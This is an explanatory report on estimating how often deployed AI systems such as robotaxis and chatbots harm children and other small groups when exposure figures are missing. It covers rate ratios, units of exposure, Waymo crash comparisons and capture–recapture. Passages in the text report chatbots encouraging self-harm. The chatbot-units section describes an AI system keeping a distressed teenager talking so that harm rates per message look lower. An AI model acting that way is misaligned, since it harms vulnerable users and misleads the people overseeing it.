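# Estimating how often a deployed AI system harms small or vulnerable groups when nobody knows how much those groups use or meet it

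## Harm rates and the missing denominator

A harm rate compares how often something causes harm with how often it could have. Road safety researchers quote injuries per million miles, and epidemiologists quote cases per thousand people per year. The same measure applies to AI systems that the public already uses or meets, such as robotaxis (self-driving taxis), driver assistance and chatbots. Somebody usually counts at least some of the harms these systems cause, but outsiders often cannot find out how many miles, conversations or encounters the count covers. For a small group such as children or wheelchair users, the operating company may not know either, so anyone estimating the group's harm rate has to work without that number.

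### The basic terms

Suppose a company's delivery robots pass pedestrians two million times in a year and knock down 40 of them. The *harm* in this case is a knockdown. In general, a harm is an event that leaves a person injured or otherwise worse off, defined precisely enough that two people working from the same records would reach the same count. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, counted in a stated unit, in this case one encounter between a robot and a pedestrian. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it almost identically, as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *harm rate* is harms divided by exposure, which here is 40 in two million, or 20 per million encounters.

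Suppose 100,000 of the encounters involved people over 75, and five of the 40 victims were over 75. The harm rate for people over 75 is then 50 per million encounters. The rate for everyone else is 35 in 1.9 million, or about 18 per million. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *rate ratio* of 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean both groups suffer harm equally often per encounter.

Five is a small number, though, and in another year the same robots on the same streets might have knocked down two people over 75, or nine. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. The usual 95% interval is calculated with a method that, if repeated on many fresh sets of data, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. For five knockdowns in 100,000 encounters, the interval runs from about 16 to 117 per million. It accounts only for chance, so it does not widen if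 the company miscounted the encounters or never heard about half the knockdowns.

### Why counts alone mislead

Most public evidence on AI harms consists of counts without the denominators needed to calculate rates. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He gives the example of reported AI harms doubling in a year. The systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the count is equally consistent with all of them.

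Knowing how many organisations have adopted a system does not supply the missing denominator. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped is unknown because neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it.

Reports of chatbot harm can increase while the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated the exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a bad reply grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On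 these estimates, the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%.

The estimate rests on strong assumptions. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot in both years, so their exposure curve reflects only changes in user numbers. After allowing for rough errors in all four figures, they put the probability that exposure rose while the rate fell at only 59%.

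Self-driving cars are a similar case. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found that the monthly number of press-reported incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downwards. That drift could easily be due to chance, since a slope at least as steep would appear about 27% of the time if there were no real change.

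Some compilers of incident data warn against reading their counts as rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates incidence or the risk of any vendor's products. The counts depend on who publishes reports of failures, and a single research site supplies the largest share of the registry's sources.

Santoro makes one exception to his argument, writing that the problem "largely does not exist" for autonomous vehicles. Crashes and injuries are easy to count, and he holds that mandatory reporting, registration databases and vehicle telemetry also make exposure observable, so regulators can compare companies by crashes per million miles.

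### Three different gaps

A denominator for the whole public would still not show how often small groups are harmed. Santoro wants denominators in healthcare split by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because a good average can hide a bad rate for some patients. Three separate things can be missing when estimating a group's harm rate, and people who complain of "no data" tend not to distinguish them.

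Total exposure may be unknown. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, those companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far the vehicles travel. The agency therefore publishes crash counts unadjusted for exposure, and it cautions that a company with more crashes may also run more vehicles over many more miles.

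Sometimes the total is at least roughly known, but the group's share of it is not. OpenAI publishes a good deal about who uses ChatGPT, but its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* gives usage shares only for users over 18. The age breakdown in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only people who reported their age, and the youngest band in OpenAI's chart of messages by age is 18 to 24. None of these figures gives the share of conversations that involve a 14-year-old.

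The record of the harm may also not show who suffered it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which sets out the crash form as it stood before June 2025, has a field for what the vehicle hit. For people on foot or on bicycles, the choices are pedestrian, cyclist and other non-motorist, so a six-year-old and a forty-year-old on foot are both entered as pedestrians. The injury field holds only the worst injury that anyone alleged. A written narrative might supply this detail, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

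### From shares to a rate ratio

A short derivation shows which calculation each gap blocks. The number of harms on record for a group is the product of four quantities:

recorded harms in the group = total exposure × group share of exposure × group's harm rate × probability of being recorded

Write *E* for total exposure and *p* for the group's share of it. Let *h₁* be the group's harm rate and *r₁* the probability that a harm to one of its members reaches the record, with *h₀* and *r₀* for everyone else. Then:

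recorded harms, group = *E* × *p* × *h₁* × *r₁*

recorded harms, everyone else = *E* × (1 − *p*) × *h₀* × *r₀*

Divide the upper line by the lower one, and *E* cancels. If *c* is the group's share of all recorded harms, the left-hand side becomes *c*/(1 − *c*). On the right, *h₁*/*h₀* is the rate ratio, and *r₁*/*r₀* is the relative reporting, *b*, which equals 1 when harms to the group are exactly as likely to reach the record as harms to anyone else. Rearranging gives:

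**rate ratio = [*c*/(1 − *c*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ *b***

Because total exposure has dropped out, an analyst who doesn't know how many miles a fleet drove can still work out whether children fare worse than adults, provided that *p* and *b* are known and the harms are labelled by group. Without those labels, *c* can't be calculated. Santoro's claim that a count without a denominator is uninterpretable is therefore slightly too strong for comparisons between groups, which can use a share of exposure instead of the total. The claim holds for absolute risk, because a rate ratio of 3 may mean three times a negligible danger or three times a grave one, and telling them apart requires *E*.

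In an invented example with *b* set to 1, a database holds 100 recorded harms, and 12 of the victims belong to the group, so *c*/(1 − *c*) is 12/88, or about 0.136.

| Group share of exposure (*p*) | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 2.6 | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| 12% | 0.136 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.75 |

If the group accounts for 5% of exposure, it suffers harm at 2.6 times the rate of everyone else. If it accounts for 25%, its rate is less than half of theirs. The interval lies entirely above 1 at 5% and entirely below 1 at 25%. These intervals are calculated as if *p* were known exactly, so they reflect only the sampling error in a hundred records. A thousand more records would narrow every interval in the table but would not help show which row is correct.

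Vaccine researchers use the same formula under the name *screening method*. They compare the vaccinated share of people who fell ill with the vaccinated share of the population, and one minus the ratio is the vaccine's effectiveness. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines against Laboratory-Confirmed COVID-19*, a study from Hungary, dates the method's first use to 1980 and credits its popularity to a 1993 paper by Paddy Farrington. The method suits places with few resources because it needs no data on people who stayed well apart from the coverage figure.

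In *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*, Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012) used the screening method to evaluate a childhood pneumococcal vaccine and checked the results against a case-control study, which compares sick children with other children recruited from the same communities. For disease caused by the strains in the vaccine, the two methods agreed to within five percentage points in three years out of four. For disease caused by any pneumococcal strain, the screening method estimated effectiveness at 41% in 2007, 2% in 2008 and −240% in 2009. Taken literally, the last figure means that vaccinated children fell ill at 3.4 times the rate of unvaccinated children.

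By 2009 about 97% of children had received at least one dose, leaving about 3% unvaccinated. Only about one of the 100 children who got sick that year was unvaccinated. If three had been, the formula would have given an effectiveness of zero. Cohen and colleagues recommend the method as a quick preliminary check, to be confirmed with more accurate methods.

### Small groups, vulnerable groups and rare harms

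Small groups normally face the problem seen in 2009. Suppose a group makes up 1% of exposure and its true harm rate is double everyone else's. On average, it would account for about two of every 100 recorded harms, and roughly one in seven databases of 100 harms would include none from that group.

Labelling errors also distort estimates more when a group is small. If 2% of a chatbot's users are minors, and an age-guessing tool flags all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of adults, nearly half of the flagged users are adults. If minors made up half of all users, the same error rate would mean that only about 2% of flagged users were adults. The problem remains even with diligent record-keeping. Cohen and colleagues used data from a surveillance system whose staff reviewed medical charts and asked doctors for vaccination histories, but about a third of the sick children still had no vaccination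 history on file.

A census figure can be a poor estimate of *p*, because small groups often use or meet a system much more, or much less, than their numbers suggest. Mengesha and colleagues point out that character platforms, where people chat with invented personas, have far fewer users than general chatbots but are popular with teenagers, so teenagers' share of the population probably understates their exposure there. For wheelchair users, the census figure may overstate exposure if most of a fleet's cars cannot carry a wheelchair. In the invented example, an analyst who took 12% from the census when the group's real share of exposure was 5% would report no difference and miss a rate 2.6 times as high.

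Rarity and vulnerability are separate. A group is rare if its *p* is small, whatever its harm rate. Left-handed pedestrians are a minority, but nobody expects a robotaxi to hit them more often than other pedestrians. A group is vulnerable if its members are more likely to be harmed per exposure, or suffer worse harm. Vulnerable groups can be large, as pedestrians are in any city centre.

Public health writers have used the word "vulnerable" loosely, as *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality* observes, though some now break it into parts. *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?* separates differences in exposure to the virus from differences in susceptibility and in the consequences of the disease. The same distinctions apply to AI systems. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work every night is more likely to appear in crash records because of exposure alone, and that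 exposure belongs in *p*. Greater susceptibility raises the rate ratio. Worse consequences affect neither figure unless the analyst counts severe harms separately, because a bruise and a broken hip each add one to the total.

A rare harm, such as death in a robotaxi crash, has a low rate for everybody. As robotaxis drive more miles, there will eventually be enough deaths to estimate the overall rate. More miles help much less in estimating the rate for a rare group if nobody records what share of the miles involves that group.

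People who talk to a chatbot about suicide are a rare and vulnerable group, but harm to them is not necessarily rare. They make up 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which is well over a million people a week, given that ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025. If the estimate that one in three such conversations gets a bad reply is anywhere near right, bad replies to them were not rare in 2025. Recorded injuries and deaths are much rarer. Mengesha and colleagues found eight individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 2025 combined.

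## Choosing the group, the harm and the unit of exposure

To estimate how often a chatbot harms users in crisis, an analyst has to choose who belongs to the group, whether to count bad replies or the much rarer injuries and deaths, and what counts as one opportunity for harm. These choices can move a group's rate from below everyone else's to above it, even when nothing about the system has changed.

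### Defining the group and the harm

The harm records and the exposure figures need to define the group in the same way. A hospital may record that an injured pedestrian is deaf, but someone counting pedestrians from a roadside camera can't tell who is deaf. Dividing injuries to all disabled pedestrians by encounters with people who visibly use a wheelchair or white cane gives too high a rate, because the injuries come from a larger group than the encounters. Age can cause a similar mismatch. A police report may give a date of birth, whereas software that labels people in camera footage estimates age from height and build, and will label some short adults as children.

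The worst harms matter most, but a small group suffers too few of them to give a stable rate. An analyst can instead count a *precursor*, an event that sometimes leads to the harm and happens more often. For example, driving past a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, but it could injure a child crossing in front of the bus.

NHTSA chose this precursor when it investigated Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a bus that is loading or unloading, is about to start or is just finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. The wording matters because Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again too early. A count of cars that failed to stop, which is how many drivers would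 define the offence, could have missed them.

A precursor can be used to measure injury risk only if the two rise and fall together. A self-driving fleet that passed stopped school buses at walking pace might break the law as often as other cars but injure fewer children.

### One set of collisions, three rate ratios

In an invented city, robotaxis drive 10 million miles in a year and hit 60 pedestrians, 12 of them children. People cross streets on foot 400 million times that year, and robotaxis encounter pedestrians 5 million times. An encounter here means that a robotaxi comes within 20 metres of someone in the road or about to step into it.

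| Unit | Children's exposure | Adults' exposure | Hits per million, children | Hits per million, adults | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 10 million | the same 10 million | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| Street crossings | 40 million | 360 million | 0.30 | 0.13 | 2.25 |
| Encounters | 1 million | 4 million | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Vehicle miles are the least informative unit for children, because each mile counts towards both groups' exposure and cancels out of the ratio. The ratio of 0.25 is 12 divided by 48, and would be the same whether children made up a tenth or half of the people on the street.

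Children are more likely than adults to be hit by a robotaxi on any given crossing. This fleet does a lot of school runs, so 1 in 40 crossings by children involves a robotaxi, compared with 1 in 90 crossings by adults. When a robotaxi meets a pedestrian, it is as likely to hit a child as an adult. A parent deciding whether to let a child walk to school would want the rate per crossing, while an engineer checking whether the cars handle children worse than adults would want the rate per encounter.

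A simple identity connects miles to encounters:

hits per mile = encounters per mile × hits per encounter

A low rate per mile can therefore come from careful driving or from empty streets. To find the danger to a child the cars meet, the analyst has to divide hits by encounters with children. In this city, that gives 12 hits per million encounters.

Each unit of exposure should carry about the same chance of harm, apart from the difference under study, and the analyst should be able to count the units for both groups. Vehicle miles meet neither condition for child pedestrians. A car is far more likely to hit a child while driving a mile past a school at half past eight than while driving a mile at three in the morning, when there is almost no chance of hitting one. The analyst also can't count miles separately for children and adults, because nobody can split a mile into a child's part and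 an adult's part.

Encounters do better on the first test, although a child holding a parent's hand at a crossing is in less danger than one running out between parked cars. The analyst could treat those cases as separate units, but each division makes the units harder to count.

Too narrow a unit of exposure can also hide an improvement in safety. Suppose the engineer counts only encounters in which the car has to brake hard. A car that slows down near schools will have fewer of them. If the same fraction still end with the car hitting a child, the measured rate won't improve, even though the car hits fewer children. The unit should be an event whose frequency doesn't depend on how well the system behaves.

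### Units for chatbots and medicine

Chatbot companies can count users, conversations, hours or messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion chatbot gives 30 harmful replies to teenagers and 90 to adults in a year.

| Unit | Teenagers' exposure | Adults' exposure | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 | 3.0 |
| Conversations | 3 million | 9 million | 1.0 |
| Hours | 1.5 million | 3 million | 0.67 |
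| Messages | 90 million | 90 million | 0.33 |

The teenagers in this example start three times as many conversations per person as the adults and send three times as many messages in each one. Their harm rate relative to the adults' is therefore lower per message than per user, so a company that wanted to look good would publish the rate per message, while a lawyer suing it would prefer the rate per user.

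Messages and hours are poor units for this harm because the chatbot can influence both. If it keeps a distressed teenager talking all night, it adds hundreds of harmless messages to the denominator, and the rate per message falls. A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asked for one recipe and someone who talks to the chatbot every night. Conversations seem a reasonable compromise within one product but are hard to compare across products, since one app may open a new conversation for every question while another keeps a single thread running for months.

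The nearest equivalent of an encounter with a child is a conversation in which the user reveals suicidal thoughts, which is the unit that Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate. The chance of harm varies much less among these conversations than among all conversations. But only the company can count them directly, and it needs software to recognise them. If that software misses the way teenagers talk about suicide, it will undercount their exposure, and dividing separately reported harms by that count would overstate teenagers' rate of harm.

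For medicine, Santoro considers three units of exposure. The smallest is a single output of the model, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician ever sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and health records rarely let anyone trace an injury to a particular one. A larger unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these decisions if their records flagged them, but most records do not. The largest is the patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way. Encounters are the easiest to approximate from existing data, but counting them treats a trivial use of AI the same as one that settled the diagnosis.

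Santoro points out that each unit would give a different rate for the same harms and imply a different view of who is responsible. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between groups. If disabled patients have as many injuries per stay as other patients, but stay twice as long and trigger twice as many outputs, their injury rate per output would be half as high, making their care look safer.

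None of these rates would establish that AI caused the injuries. As Santoro says, that takes a controlled comparison with care given without it.

### Robotaxi crashes per mile

Published robotaxi rates use vehicle miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. They started from 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and the records covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, non-crashes such as a parking gate arm hitting a car, and two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. That left 736.

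Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, whereas human drivers don't report many of their minor collisions. To make the two comparable, the three researchers read the narrative of each incident and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and kept both sets, which together make up 22% of the 736 incidents.

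These judgements are subjective and the narratives often lack detail, but police involvement offers one check that supports the coding. The companies' reports mentioned it in 68% of the incidents coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no.

Of the remaining 159 incidents, 89 involved cars from Waymo, 50 from Cruise, and 20 from Zoox and other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. Santoro's view that autonomous vehicles largely escape the denominator problem therefore holds only for Waymo, because it chose to publish its mileage.

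Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two of these crashes, its rate was about the same as that of human drivers.

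The study contains far less information about *vulnerable road users*, people on the road without a vehicle body around them. Waymo's driverless cars had one crash with a pedestrian (about 4.2 expected at human crash rates over the same mileage), three with cyclists (about 2.5 expected) and one with a motorcyclist (about 2.5 expected).

The ratio is 0.24 for pedestrians (interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 for cyclists (interval 0.38 to 3.69). The counts are so small that Waymo's cars could plausibly be much safer than human drivers for either group, or more dangerous. The study does not support applying its headline figure of 68% to cyclists.

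The choice of harm also affected the figures for these groups more than for others. Companies had to report even extremely minor incidents with vulnerable road users, and the researchers judged that people would have told the police about only six of the 39 incidents involving pedestrians, compared with 26 of the 36 side-on collisions between vehicles. Counting only the incidents that people would have reported to the police therefore reduced the pedestrian share of the total from 5.3% to 3.8%.

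Ten of the 736 incidents involved users of micromobility devices, such as electric scooters, and four were serious enough to keep. Police data do not identify these devices, so the researchers had no crash rate for human drivers to compare with and left such crashes out of the comparison by crash type.

Miles are also an uneven measure of passengers' exposure, because Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Part of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from carrying fewer people, though an empty car can still injure pedestrians.

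### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, and the latest release covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes in which anyone reported an injury with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crash involves | Crashes in Teoh and colleagues | Expected at human rate | Injury crashes in Waymo's data | Expected at human rate |
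|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 43 |

Waymo reports that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues found no clear difference for either group.

Some of the contrast arises because Waymo's release covers more than five times as many miles, so chance affects its counts less. The outcomes also differ, because Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries if a person would have reported them to the police.

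The two sources also handle unreported human crashes in opposite ways. Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's count. Waymo instead raises the human crash rate, using a NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If only 68 of every 100 crashes are reported, the correction raises the human rate by about 47%.

This correction is open to challenge because it applies a single national figure to every city and every type of crash. But without it, the expected numbers would be about 63 for pedestrians and 44 for cyclists, and Waymo's reductions would still be roughly 89% and 80%.

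Location matters more. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles driven by humans, about four times the 0.08 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. For cyclists, Waymo's figure is nearly five times theirs.

The injury rates for individual cities show where the gap comes from. In Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark for all injury crashes is 2.49 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.73. The correction for unreported crashes could explain that difference by itself. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco proper. Waymo starts from county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have high crash rates.

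The result for cyclists could depend on the choice of benchmark. At the human rates in the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles would produce about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be clearly fewer than expected, but the difference between its nine cyclist crashes and the expected 14 could be due to chance. This is only a rough check, because it compares injury crashes with police-reported crashes of every severity.

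For people on foot and on bicycles, Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer of the two, even though Waymo has an interest in the outcome. A car passes many more pedestrians per mile in central San Francisco than in the suburbs, and weighting by neighbourhood partly corrects for that. The company also publishes the files needed to repeat the calculation. But the adjustment still uses vehicle miles, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This is a serious gap for children, who are on the streets mainly at particular hours.

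These figures also depend on what counts as one event. Both sources count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total. According to Waymo's page, the US had 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles in 2022. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers if its rate were compared with the human crash rate, even though it is below the human rate for crashed vehicles.

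Neither source gives a rate for children or for disabled pedestrians. Any number of the seven pedestrian injury crashes could have involved children. Even if the federal crash form recorded pedestrians' age and disability, the miles driven would not show how often a car met a child or a person in a wheelchair.

### Children near schools

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty. The girl got out of a vehicle waiting in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the one in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her.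 She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

NHTSA opened its own investigation five days later to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Investigators can work on that question using video and vehicle data, without a denominator.

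The collision does not show how dangerous Waymo's cars are to children compared with human drivers, because that depends on how often the cars pass children without hitting them. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The published copy of Waymo's reply contains no figures.

Trips through school zones would be a useful unit, because a company can count them from maps and vehicle logs without guessing anyone's age. The company would still have to define the zone carefully. The girl was crossing in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one, so an analyst who counted only the slower zone would have left her out.

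A stopped school bus is an even better marker of children's presence. NHTSA has been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses since October 2025, after media reports that a car had driven around one. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, according to an email from NHTSA to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In December NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to turn those cases into a rate.

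In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as Education Week (2026) reported. That figure can't serve as the denominator for the 19 cases because it covers the whole country instead of one city, and "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000.

A comparison with human drivers has the same problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, a preliminary account by the NTSB (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January in which six vehicles passed a bus while it was picking up children. Only one was a Waymo car. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

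Five other vehicles did the same or worse, but that doesn't show that Waymo's cars obey the law more often. The bus's stop-arm cameras record vehicles that fail to stop or stay stopped, but they don't count the drivers who waited.

Waymo said it had installed a software fix on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the fix was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents it identified is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

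Those later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but they do not show whether the problem became more or less common. The formula for the rate ratio applies here too, with the period after the fix in place of the group. Suppose 60% of incidents came after the fix. If 80% of the encounters with stopped buses also did, the rate ratio is (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.8/0.2), or about 0.38, and the rate fell by more than 60%. If only half the encounters came after the fix, the ratio is 1.5, and the rate rose by half. Both percentages of encounters are invented, because Waymo has not published the real one. The calculation also assumes people were equally likely to report a violation before and after the fix, which is doubtful given the publicity.

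Vehicle miles would be a bad substitute for encounters with school buses. Robotaxis keep driving through the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so violations per mile would fall in July even if the software had not changed. Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March calls for similar caution, because part of that period was summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it.

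## Counting harms when reports are incomplete

The Austin school district could document 19 illegal passes partly because its buses carry cameras. Most harms aren't filmed. A harm like that is counted only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and tells a company, regulator, lawyer or journalist, who then puts it on record.

Small differences between groups at each step multiply into a larger difference in reporting. Suppose each of the four steps is 20% less likely when the victim belongs to the group. Relative reporting, *b*, is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A group harmed at twice everyone else's rate will appear to be harmed at only 0.82 times their rate.

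### Who reaches the record

Several things move *b* away from 1. News-based databases over-represent events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so they are likely to miss more harms to people who speak other languages. A child may not recognise a manipulative conversation as harmful, or may hide it from parents. Someone who distrusts the police may not report a collision. A person who depends on a carer may need the carer's help to complain, even when the carer chose the product.

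Media interest can push *b* above 1. The nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica reported minor injuries, and two federal agencies investigated. An adult with the same injuries would probably have attracted less attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, found that sudden events that suit a lawsuit or a news story are more likely to be reported than harms that are private, build up slowly or have come to seem normal. For children, *b* may therefore be above 1 for robotaxi collisions and below 1 for chatbot conversations.

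Official road data also undercount some groups more than others. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compared NHTSA's police-reported figures with hospital data and found that the police figures were about 16% lower for non-fatal pedestrian injuries and 37% lower for non-fatal cyclist injuries. By those figures, an injured cyclist is three-quarters as likely as an injured pedestrian to appear in police records (0.63 ÷ 0.84).

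One database entry may also represent one harm, thousands of harms or a repeat of an earlier entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbot conversations involving suicide and self-harm. Their software estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries about problems affecting many users. A second news-based collection, run by the OECD, had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

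In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to identify the victims in 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and found 1,513 harmed subjects. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. They conclude that harm is "amplified up to three times" for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

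These counts are good evidence that AI systems harm people in all three groups, but they are not evidence that the groups' harm rates are three times as high, because incident reports do not show how often each group uses or meets AI. The same figure would result if the groups had three times the exposure or three times the press coverage, or if their exposure, coverage and harm rate were each 44% higher.

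Media interest is an especially likely explanation for the number of reports about political elites. A faked video of a senator is almost always newsworthy, while one of a shop assistant may never reach a reporter. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same database, cautions that its figures "are not representative of all AI harm incidents".

### Estimating the missing harms from two lists

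Two incomplete lists of the same harms can be used to estimate how many harms are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator lists 60 injuries from delivery robots in a year and hospitals list 40, with 20 injuries on both lists. The hospitals' list contains 20 of the regulator's 60, or a third. If it also contains a third of all injuries, there must be 120 in total:

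estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

This formula tends to overestimate when the counts are small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving (61 × 41) ÷ 21 − 1, or about 118, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 146. Together the lists contain 80 different injuries, so about 38 are on neither list.

The number of harms missing from every list can be large. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* covers four months of road crashes in Bamako, Mali, in 2012. Health facilities recorded 3,587 victims and the police recorded 1,432, with 603 victims on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 8,500 victims, nearly twice the 4,416 on the two lists combined.

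The method assumes that both lists draw on the same set of harms, that the analyst matches records correctly, and that being on one list does not make a harm more or less likely to be on the other. The last assumption often fails. Suppose there were really 200 robot injuries. Independent lists of 60 and 40 would share about 12. But serious injuries are more likely to reach both lists, and hospital staff may tell the regulator about some of their patients. If that raises the overlap to 20, the analyst will again estimate 120 and miss 80 injuries. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the three counts, because independent lists and a true total of 120 could produce the same ones.

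Positive dependence like this is a particular problem for vulnerable groups, because the same obstacle can keep a harm off both lists. A man who speaks no English and has no carer to help him may reach neither a hospital nor a regulator. Capture–recapture would then underestimate the harms to his group. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. It can occur, for example, when people who go to hospital are less likely to contact the regulator.

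For AI harms, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's collection would make a poor pair, since both rely on news reports and a case that no journalist covered appears in neither. With three or more lists, an analyst can model some of the dependence between them. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* did this for 2,590 people in New Zealand, using models with terms for associations between databases, though the number of crashes missing from every database is still an extrapolation.

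Readers can check a two-list estimate with a calculator, and this is sometimes worth doing. In January 2026 the journal PLOS One retracted a capture–recapture study of road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the study's estimated totals do not follow from its own counts.

### Pedestrians who use wheelchairs

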